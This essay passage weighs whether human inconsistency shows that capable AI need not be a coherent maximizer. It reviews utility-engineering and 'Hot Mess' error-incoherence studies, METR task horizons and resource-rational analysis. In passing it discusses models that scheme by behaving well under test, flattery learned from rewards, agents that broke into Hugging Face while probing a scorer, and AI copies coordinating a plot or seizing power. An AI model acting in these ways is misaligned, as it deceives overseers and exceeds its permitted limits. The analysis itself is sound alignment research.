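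A modern woman who uses contraception learned in modern surroundings, so she is a new system rather than an already trained one behaving strangely in a new environment. Pope expects behavior to differ more between two systems with different training than within one system whose surroundings change. He concludes that the evolution argument makes AI systems look less predictable than they are.

He also argues that selection could not have made early humans want fitness, because they had no concept of it. He compares trying to do so to landing a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its body at take-off. An AI system will have a concept of human values while developers are still training it, and gradient descent changes its values and thinking directly.

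Yudkowsky's other favourite example is ice cream. People evolved to like honey and meat, and then they invented ice cream, which pleased their taste buds more than any food their ancestors ate. Pope thinks there is a simpler explanation, that people want more ice cream because inborn circuits reward them for eating it. If the same thing can happen to an AI system, developers should avoid rewarding it for bad actions. Pope concedes that this may not be easy, since developers often train the reward function too and don't know exactly what it rewards.

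Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that the difference makes a friendly AI less likely. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. A neural network can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent can produce a system that behaves like a friend in each familiar case without being friendly in general. This is plausible, but it's a guess about which solutions training reaches most easily, and researchers could test it.

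*Human Values Are Contingent* also questions whether comparing AI training to childhood is more reassuring than comparing it to evolution. It suggests that people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe because early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, which works because all human brains are alike. An AI system has no human body and starts with nothing like a human brain, so it has to learn how pain affects people as a fact about something foreign. If that is right, giving an AI system the experiences of a well-raised child would not give it the child's values.

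A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* offers a more modest defence of the evolution argument, which is that a good training score doesn't show how a system achieves it, so nobody can infer from the score alone what the system will do in new conditions. Evolution is one example, but the claim doesn't depend on it. The post itself accepts that selecting things by some standard can produce things with other goals. Pope's objections also leave that claim intact, but they undermine the stronger claim that AI systems will stray as far from their developers' aims as people do from maximizing genetic fitness.

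The critic would prefer to drop the comparison, because researchers can now study how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations. The critic thinks even poor evidence of this kind is better than an analogy. Similarly, nobody should estimate the deaths in a particular war from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people when there is direct evidence about that war.

### The processes side by side

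| | Evolution | A brain's learning from birth | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes of a population | The connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| What the process favours | Traits that lead to surviving offspring | Accurate predictions, and thoughts that led to reward | Accurate predictions of text, then answers that score well |
| How much it can pass on | About 750 megabytes of DNA, which changes by a few bits per generation | Whatever a brain can store from a lifetime of experience | Whatever billions or trillions of parameters can store |
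| When feedback arrives | Once per generation | All the time | With every batch of examples |
| Who steers it | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner, within limits set by inborn rewards | Developers, who choose the data and the scores |

The figure for DNA comes from the three billion bases in the human genome. Each base is one of four letters and so holds two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. For example, if one child in eight survives to reproduce, selection conveys three bits per generation. Over 10,000 generations, that would come to 30,000 bits, which is less than 4 kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome.

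Gradient descent resembles childhood learning much more than evolution in what it changes and in how much it can pass on. It also resembles childhood learning in the timing of its feedback. Natural selection gives one result per life, which doesn't show which of a person's millions of actions helped. A child who touches a hot stove learns at once that it was a mistake. Gradient descent is more precise still, because it calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the score. But when developers train a system on long tasks, they often give one score for a whole attempt, which, somewhat like natural selection, leaves it unclear which actions helped.

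Both comparisons are weakest on steering. Another essay, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to dog breeding instead. People bred dogs for particular surroundings and behaviour, much as developers choose a model's training data and rewards. Many breeds now hardly ever attack people unprompted, and those that do are mostly the ones bred for aggression. The essay also points out that childhood lacks this kind of control. People can feel good when they insult or cheat someone, and neither they nor their parents can switch those rewards off.

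The essay's own example shows the limits of steering. Superintelligent dogs might decide that the best future is full of happy dogs and ideal owners, and real people might not be ideal owners. The essay also claims that developers have complete control over what they reward. This is an overstatement because, as Pope points out, developers often don't know exactly what their reward functions reward. For example, a model trained to please its users may learn to flatter them. Breeders at least had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and as a group they were always stronger than their dogs.

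### Learning from human text

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, and only later reward it for good answers. Evolution has no equivalent of pretraining, since genes don't transmit writing. A child also learns a great deal by listening and reading, but she has a body, wants and inborn rewards before she understands a word.

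The closest match comes from *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which argues that human values are mainly concepts in language, and that people learn them largely by prediction before simpler rewards connect them to behaviour. If so, a pretrained model would already have much of what makes up human values, and developers would only need to connect it to the model's behaviour. But the essay warns at the outset that it goes well beyond the science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects.

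Yudkowsky and Soares think that predicting people is very different from being like them. A system can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, or what friends say without being friendly. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between two aliens from trillions of examples. That person would learn a lot about the aliens without coming to share their feelings.

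The essay on selective breeding agrees that knowing what people value is not the same as caring about it. Before further training, a model can imitate many kinds of character, including hostile ones. But the essay argues that later training can connect the model's concepts to its behaviour, as when a model recognizes that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently questions it. This is better evidence than the box because it is something models actually do. It shows that the connection is possible in familiar cases, but not that it would hold in a much more powerful system.

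Pretraining also affects what we can learn from AI about inference A (that capable AI need not be a maximizer because people aren't). Language models learn from text written by people, so a model that makes the same inconsistent choices as people may have copied them. That would show little about whether learning in general produces inconsistent agents, because a system that learned without human examples might make different mistakes or fewer of them.

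### Maximizing the signal and maximizing something else

People don't maximize their fitness, which is evolution's training signal, and most don't seem to maximize reward, which is the training signal in individual learning. But an agent can fail to maximize its training signal and still be an ideal maximizer of something else. The agent that walks past the blue door, for example, could be an ideal maximizer of the number of red things it reaches. The evidence for the premise that people fall short of ideal maximizers therefore comes from the choice experiments, not from contraception or the refusal of pure reward.

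The comparison with evolution predicts that an AI system will want things that went along with a high score in training, but it makes no firm prediction about whether the system will want them consistently. Hubinger and colleagues write their equations as if the system maximizes its own objective, and they say in a footnote that they assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They don't know whether searching is necessary or sufficient for coherence. People search through plans and still contradict themselves, so in humans searching wasn't sufficient for the strict coherence of decision theory. Evolution is thus a good example of a process that produces agents with unintended goals, but a poor example of one that produces agents that pursue a single goal without limit.

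The comparison with childhood predicts a system with many values that vary in strength from one situation to another. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described the alternatives as ruthless, coherent utility optimization and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Pope and Turner do expect some consistency, because a baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so learning should discourage such dithering. An adult who refuses the murder pill is protecting her values from change, which instrumental convergence also leads us to expect of a maximizer.

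It is unclear how far such a system would keep resolving its conflicts as it became more capable. In a discussion under *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, one participant accepts the theory for very basic learning systems but wonders if larger ones that run for longer would develop higher-level goals. People do this to some extent when they adopt a religion or a career and judge their smaller wishes by it. They rarely end up with just one goal, but they don't live for centuries and can't directly edit their own brains.

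The two comparisons also differ in how many examples they supply. Evolution supplies one, since it produced only one species that can plan in this way. If childhood is the training process, there have been many billions of examples, and as far as anyone knows, none of them produced an ideal maximizer. They support inference A less strongly than so many examples normally would, because all these brains started with nearly the same genes and inborn rewards. They are closer to billions of runs of one training program than to billions of different programs, so they can't show what a program with different rewards would produce.

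## Do AI models depart from maximization in the way people do?

Human evidence covers only one kind of learner, and language models are another. Researchers can give them the tests that economists and psychologists first gave to people. They can also ask a model the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers carrying over, which is hard to do with a person.

### Budgets and preferences

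In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT, OpenAI's language model, divide budgets in four kinds of problem, involving risk, time, food and other people's welfare. Its choices fitted the maximization of a utility function more closely than those of people in a parallel experiment and in earlier studies. This fit hardly changed when Chen and colleagues made GPT's output more random or gave it a different age or gender, but it did change with the wording of the problem.

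GPT was more consistent than people within one format, but like people, it was sensitive to the format. The result is now mostly of historical interest because models have improved greatly since 2023. It also has the weakness of every consistency score, which is that a simple rule can get a perfect one.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a much broader test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Their method has four steps:

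1. They show a model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
2. They repeat the question, also with the outcomes in the opposite order, and record how often the model picks each one.
3. They give each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and look for the values that best reproduce the recorded answers.
4. They check how well these values predict the model's choices.

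The third step assumes that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property law has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so 500 averages and 500 variances could not reproduce just any set of answers. A good fit is therefore informative, unlike Shah's function that fits every agent.

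The fit improved as models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Circular preferences became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a circle. Random answers would produce circles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. More capable models also valued a gamble at closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, even when they had to work out the odds themselves, as with an election.

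These results count against inference A. They resemble the finding that more able truck drivers contradict themselves less, but cover a much wider range of ability. If the trend continued, very capable models would be closer to ideal maximizers than people are.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models but did not put the same 500 outcomes to people, so nobody knows whether people's preferences would be circular more or less often than those of the largest models. The prompt also doesn't let a model say it has no preference. A model that always answers "A" will seem to like both outcomes equally once the experimenters swap their order, although it may have no view about either.

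A model's average error on gambles doesn't show whether its errors follow the human pattern. It could value most gambles almost perfectly and still choose like Kahneman and Tversky's respondents when one option is certain. To find out, researchers would have to give it pairs of problems like those Allais devised and count how often its choices within a pair contradict each other.

The preferences were also only stated, since no model received what it chose. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is still well short of always, so the form of the question still affects the answer.

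In their best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny this preference if someone asks it directly. Mazeika and colleagues take the hidden trade-off to be the model's real value, but the model may be like Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, who seemed to have no definite preference until someone asked.

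The way these exchange rates are calculated magnifies small errors. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose a is 0.5 for American lives, and one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life. Then one Japanese life has the same utility as e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10, American lives. If the true gap is 0.65, the figure is less than 4.

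Models resembled people more closely in choices about time. Mazeika and colleagues gave them a choice between 1,000 dollars now and another sum in one to 60 months. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve fitted their answers better, and an exponential curve fitted worse. On a hyperbolic curve, a sum A paid after t months is worth A / (1 + kt), where k is a constant. If k is 0.25, 120 dollars next month is worth 96 dollars today, so 100 dollars today is the better choice. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth 25 and about 28 dollars, so the later payment is the better choice.

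Present bias causes this reversal in people, but Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether models reverse. They emphasize instead that hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to the distant future. They also excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

### Errors that vary between runs

Since his 2023 survey of opinions about coherence, Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues have tried to measure something similar in AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and ask whether it fails in the same way each time. They split its average error into two parts:

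error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every run makes the same mistake, to 1, when the mistakes cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each test 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to three imaginary models, each with ten tests.

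| Model's results on ten tests | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same eight and always fails the other two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 80% of runs | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Fails all ten every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same error rate but fail in different ways. The third is useless, yet it has the lowest possible error incoherence. For a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate p, so a model that improves on the test also becomes more incoherent by this measure.

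Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models of different sizes. The first three were among the leading models when the team did the work in summer 2025, but newer ones have long since replaced them. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), MMLU, repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would mind being shut down.

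Each question usually received at least 30 answers. On the two exams, the worked examples shown before the question also varied, so part of the variance comes from changes in context that should not affect the answer. This is similar to framing effects in people.

Error incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer, in every model and task. Longer reasoning may be a sign of a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence but was about as accurate as the shorter half. The same was true of software repairs when they split the runs by the number of actions the model took.

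On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable. How the behaviour is interpreted depends on the method, because Mazeika and colleagues would record it as near-indifference between two outcomes, which is coherent.

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but size had mixed effects on error incoherence, the share of error due to variance. As Qwen3 models got larger, incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma3 models, but not in Meta's Llama3 models. Incoherence can rise even while a model improves. If bias² and variance are both 0.2 in a small model and fall to 0.05 and 0.1 in a larger one, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.15, but the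 share due to variance rises from a half to two thirds.

Hägele and colleagues then trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking small steps downhill. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as evidence that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably.

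I would read this experiment more cautiously. The models always took the same steps from the same starting point, so the variance came from different starting points, not repeated runs. If the starting points surround the lowest point evenly, a model that always stops halfway will finish in a ring around it. Its average position will be exactly right, so it will show no bias even though it makes the same mistake from every direction.

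They also found that averaging answers reduces error incoherence. When they averaged E answers from o4-mini to the same science question, the variance fell to roughly 1/E of its original size and the bias did not change. If bias² and variance both start at 0.1, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.003 and error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. Raising the limit on how long models could reason helped slightly in most cases. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo a deleted file or a sent email and try again.

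### The nearly perfect model

The paper's abstract suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure can't support this conclusion. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If the second figure is bias², then

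error incoherence = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) = 0.999

so the model is almost as incoherent as the measure allows. These are very nearly the figures for a model that passes a test 999 times in 1,000. Its error is also 200 times smaller than that of the first two models in the table. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured that such a model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with his interests.

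Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would prefer this model to one with the same error but more bias, because when it pursues a goal that nobody trained it to pursue, it will probably pursue a different one in another run or at another time. He accepts that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent, because in his view the measure describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, not how often it makes them.

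His reply answers a narrower question than RobertM asked. If two models make equally many mistakes, scattered mistakes are probably less dangerous than consistent ones. But the measure doesn't show how well a model pursues a goal when it succeeds. A system that succeeded at seizing power 999 times in 1,000 would have very high error incoherence.

RobertM also objects that a model might behave well in tests and pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM replies that it would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. He is right about these experiments, because a scheming model has no reason to answer an exam question wrongly.

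One commenter offered a better defence of the paper. Yudkowsky and others expect AI systems to become good at achieving goals in general before they have the right goal. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and it learned to travel to the right instead. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that training gets goals right sooner than Yudkowsky expects. The commenter thinks a fair summary would call this "extremely weak evidence", and the small models that imitate a downhill search are the paper's only direct test of the idea.

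Critics also disputed the results themselves. RobertM reads most of the experiments on size as showing that larger models are at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma3, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein says that incoherence clearly rises with size in two of the three main settings. But those two are his own 2023 survey, which asked about coherence in a different sense, and the small models trained to go downhill. He too calls the evidence from real language models mixed.

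The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. If so, longer reasoning would lead to more varied answers from any model, because of the questions themselves. This wouldn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether long tasks produce scattered errors, but the result would then show little about how models pursue goals.

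Harder tasks cause more mistakes, but more mistakes can either raise or lower error incoherence. As the table shows, a model that fails a hard task in the same way every time adds to bias. Another commenter was therefore wrong to think the finding was trivial on the assumption that all mistakes are variance.

Flawed tasks can also distort the split. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved such a problem correctly every time would fail the faulty test every time, and the measure would count these failures as bias.

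Another difficulty is that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent is to pick at random, with each move equally likely. An ideal maximizer would play this way, so its moves would look inconsistent between games.

The dispute was partly about the word "coherence." In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences fit together, whereas error incoherence concerns whether its mistakes repeat. A maximizer playing rock-paper-scissors can get varied results, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer may have no preferences at all. So the growing consistency in preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't conflict with the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found.

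One of the paper's authors conceded that the word had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. The same author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper, and the team revised both the post and the paper.

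According to the abstract of an earlier version, the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised abstract, their failures become more incoherent, and the measure is called error incoherence throughout the revised paper. But the prediction about industrial accidents remains, and some headings still describe the models themselves as more incoherent.

### Longer tasks

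The length of task that AI agents can complete has grown quickly, even though one might expect an agent to fail at long projects if its errors become more scattered the longer it works. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

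METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a task-completion time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

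These figures are uncertain. METR (March 2026) corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far beyond that the best models have gone.

This growth requires agents to stay on course much more reliably. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. To finish half the time, it can have at most an 18% chance per minute on a 3.5-minute task, about 0.3% on a 214-minute task, and about 0.07% on a 16-hour task. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

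METR's figures are compatible with the findings on error incoherence, because METR counts successes and error incoherence describes failures. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could fail the same half of 16-hour tasks every time and always complete the rest, or it could have an even chance on each task. The horizon is the same in both cases, but error incoherence is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

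One commenter found it absurd to suggest that models become less coherent as they become more capable when AI companies are competing to make agents that work for longer. Sohl-Dickstein answers that the companies are trying hard to reduce total errors, but not to change the balance between bias and variance. This seems right, but it makes his results less reassuring. Inference B depends on whether an agent can carry out a long plan, and agents are quickly getting better at that, whether their failures come mostly from bias or variance.

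Hägele and colleagues also accept that their argument doesn't cover goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently. They did not think their tasks had this problem, so their experiments don't show how common it is. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked.

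### Learning from people

Even where models resemble people, the resemblance is weak evidence about capable learners in general, because the models may have learned the behavior from human writing. A model that prefers money now to more money later, for example, has no expenses that would explain the preference.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that capable learners in general develop human inconsistencies and that only people develop them on their own. She then learns that a language model has them. She might give this result a probability of 0.9 if the inconsistencies are general, and still 0.8 if they are not, because the model learned from people. Her confidence that they are general should then rise only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

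If the system had learned without human examples, she might give it only a 0.2 probability of showing human inconsistencies, assuming they are peculiar to people. Finding them would raise her confidence that they are not peculiar to people to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The probabilities are invented, but the same observation is much weaker evidence when the learner could have copied the inconsistencies from people.

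Testing more language models doesn't solve this problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If they are right, their 23 models are closer to one independent observation than to 23.

Differences between models and people are more informative, since they appear even though models learn from human text. GPT's higher consistency scores and the rarity of circular preferences in large models suggest that models don't simply pick up human inconsistency along with human language. But the training text could also explain some of these differences. It includes economics textbooks that describe the Allais problem and explain how a rational person should answer it, so a model might answer correctly because the problem was in its training data. Developers also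 later train models to give answers that people approve of, which could make the models more consistent when answering questions than when doing tasks.

A fairer test would give people and models identically worded problems that don't appear in any textbook, then repeat the problems with different wordings and at different stages of a long task. It would also include systems that learned by trial and error without human examples. If those systems became highly capable and still showed the certainty effect or present bias, that would be evidence for inference A that didn't come from people.

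## Which differences between people and AI systems weaken the comparison?

People and AI models would work under very different conditions even if they answered identical questions. A person has one brain of fixed size, can't copy what she knows into anyone else's, and has less than a million hours to learn. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to these three limits and notes that machines need not share them. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from more words than a person could say in 5,000 years of nonstop talking.

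Each difference between people and AI systems could affect one or both of two inferences. Inference A is that capable AI need not be a maximizer, because people are capable and aren't maximizers. Inference B is that AI could be dangerous without being a maximizer, because people can be.

### When thought is cheap

Expected-utility theory judges an agent by its actions and ignores the effort of choosing them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, count that effort as a cost. On their account, the best rule of thumb h for a person to use is the one with the highest value of

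E[u(result of using h)] − E[cost of using h]

where the cost is the time and mental effort that the rule takes up and that she could have spent on something else. She doesn't work this out each time. Evolution and experience have mostly done it for her and left her with quick rules, and many of her biases are side effects of those rules.

A model from Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, shows how a habit that looks careless can be the best one available. Suppose a woman answers a long series of different questions, each with two possible answers. She wins a dollar when she is right and loses a dollar when she is wrong. In each question, one answer has a 70% chance of being right. She doesn't have that figure in her head, but she can imagine possible outcomes one at a time, and each one she imagines favours the likelier answer with probability 0.7. She picks whichever answer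 most of them favour. If q is the probability that most of them favour the likelier answer, she is right with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

If she imagines a single outcome, q is 0.7, so she is right 58% of the time and gains an average of 16 cents per question. Suppose giving an answer takes 3 seconds. The table shows her hourly earnings if imagining an outcome takes 1 second and if it takes a hundredth of a second.

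| Outcomes imagined per question | Chance of being right | Earnings per hour, 1 second each | Earnings per hour, 0.01 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 58% | $144 | $191 |
| 3 | 61% | $136 | $270 |
| 5 | 63% | $121 | $318 |
| 25 | 69% | $50 | $428 |

A person working at human speed does best to imagine one outcome, answer accordingly and move on. If one of two answers is 70% likely to be right, she will then choose the less likely one 30% of the time. This is probability matching, the error that Stanovich and West's higher-scoring students made less often. When Vul and colleagues averaged over questions of every difficulty, with equal gains and losses, imagining a single outcome was best provided answering took less than about ten times as long as imagining an outcome.

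When imagining becomes a hundred times faster, she earns the most, among the options in the table, by imagining 25 outcomes, and she then chooses the likelier answer about 98% of the time. Her bias almost disappears although her goals haven't changed. If many human inconsistencies arise in this way, they are weak evidence about a machine that thinks much faster, and this weakens inference A. The theory also fits studies, cited by Lieder and Griffiths, in which people moved from matching toward always choosing the likelier answer as the money at stake increased.

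*Resource-rational analysis* offers a similar explanation for why people dwell on the best and worst possible outcomes. Someone with time to consider only a few possibilities does well to include the ones that matter most. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* applies the idea to memory, where one crash can influence a person more than thousands of safe drives. An agent that could review every drive would not need this shortcut.

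The explanation does not cover everything. Limited thinking does not explain well why people match probabilities when the same light flashes hundreds of times, because they need to work out only once that red is more likely. The certainty effect may be a real preference, which faster thinking would not change. *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans* (Rahnev, 2020) also objects that Lieder and Griffiths present a method for building models but sometimes go on to claim that people do use their resources well. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that it is too early to know. In work on planning that they describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, and agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time.

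Even with abundant computation, no machine can maximize exactly, so AI systems will need rules of thumb and will have biases of their own. But they may not need the same rules as people. Griffiths argues that people use subgoals, which let them carry out projects far longer than they can plan in detail, because their computation is limited. Computers can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves and work in stages, such as finishing one side first, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

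Go players have found some moves by AI programs alien because they couldn't tell what the moves were for. The moves slightly improved the chance of winning much later in the game, without serving any intermediate goal. A system that planned this way in the wider world would be closer to a maximizer than people are, which counts against inference A. It would also make the danger in inference B greater than human history suggests, because opponents usually detect a human plan by its intermediate steps. So far, such planning works in small, closed worlds like board games.

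### Training on long tasks

Natural selection favoured people who left surviving offspring, which probably rarely required carrying out a ten-year plan. Developers can train an AI system directly on whether it finishes a long task, and they have a commercial reason to do so. METR has found that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, which suggests that developers are succeeding.

Training penalizes agents that drop their plans whenever something else looks attractive, which weakens inference A. But training may produce steadiness only in the task at hand. The effect on inference B is clearer, because impatience and distraction end many human plans, including harmful ones, and this training works against both.

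A commenter under *Contra "Strong Coherence"* thinks the type of training matters. Learning to predict text gives a model a target at every word, so it has little freedom in how to behave. Rewarding it only for the result sets a much narrower target but leaves open how the model reaches it. The commenter expects such rewards to sharpen a model's goals, though not necessarily to stop it from undermining itself. DragonGod asks whether reward training already shows this effect when it makes a model's answers less varied.

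### Copies

A developer can copy a trained network as often as the available computers allow, and every copy starts with all that the original learned. Griffiths remarks that being killed might not be so bad for a system that could pass its experience to another instance of itself. People can't copy what they know into one another, which is partly why they need teaching, writing and institutions. A few machines face limits similar to people's, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, and people are a better guide to those machines.

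Copying strengthens the warning in inference B, because an AI system could use copies of itself as helpers. Suppose a plot needs 20 helpers and each candidate has a 0.1 chance of agreeing to join. If the candidates are people who decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.1²⁰, effectively zero. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 0.1. Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they have different information and language models can answer the same question differently between runs. Good dispositions are copied too, so 20 copies of a system that reliably refuses would all refuse.

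AI systems can be copied, which also weakens inference A a little. Members of a company want different things, whereas copies start with the same values, so a group of them might behave more like one consistent agent. The copies would still compete, however, if each wanted resources for itself.

### Memory and self-alteration

Developers can also erase an AI system's memory between tasks or extend it far beyond a person's. Someone who pays 3 dollars for a series of trades that ends where it began will probably notice soon, but a system that forgets each round could keep paying. Without notes to itself, it would also struggle to follow a plan for months. Erasing memory therefore makes an AI system less like a maximizer, as expected from inference A, and also less dangerous than expected from inference B.

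Extending memory has the opposite effects, since a system with a complete record of its choices could check each new one against all the earlier ones. Developers who want agents to work for weeks at a time have good reason to give them lasting memory.

People can't rewrite their brains, but an AI system with access to its own code or training might be able to change its values directly. It is unclear whether such a system would turn itself into a maximizer. DragonGod asked one critic whether they would take a pill that made them maximize a simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would lose nearly everything they care about. DragonGod concludes that agents with changeable values do not make themselves into maximizers.

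Another commenter takes a position between these two, arguing that agents will tend to remove contradictions they notice among the things they care about, but won't become maximizers overall because their present preferences would oppose it. People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment did something similar when they saw that their choices broke rules they had picked themselves.

The pill is also an extreme case. Many people would probably take a milder one that removed only their present bias, since more than a quarter of the Philippine bank's clients accepted a lock on their own savings. A machine could make many small repairs like this and end up far more consistent than any person, which weakens inference A. It might also make itself more capable, which adds to the danger in inference B. The danger is greater still because the machine would probably not age and might have no equals to restrain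 it, while ambitious people have always been limited by both aging and equals.

### What one example can prove

Humans show that an agent can reach human-level capability without being closer to an ideal maximizer than humans are. They may also be evidence against the claim that agents must be closer at some higher level of capability, depending on the level at which one expected that requirement to begin.

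Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that no level of capability requires near-maximization and that there is some threshold of capability agents can't get past without it. If there is such a threshold, she thinks it lies above human level with probability s.

She then learns that people are capable and inconsistent. This could not happen if the threshold were at or below human level. Suppose it has a probability of 0.9 if there is no threshold, and the same probability if the threshold is higher up. Her new probability for the first hypothesis is

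(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × s × 0.9) = 1 / (1 + s).

| s, her probability that any threshold lies above human level | Her probability that there is no threshold, after considering people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

People are strong evidence to someone who expected agents to start resembling ideal maximizers at a low level of capability, but no evidence to someone who was sure this happens only above human level. The argument that clever machines will be maximizers usually concerns systems much cleverer than their makers, so humans provide little evidence against it.

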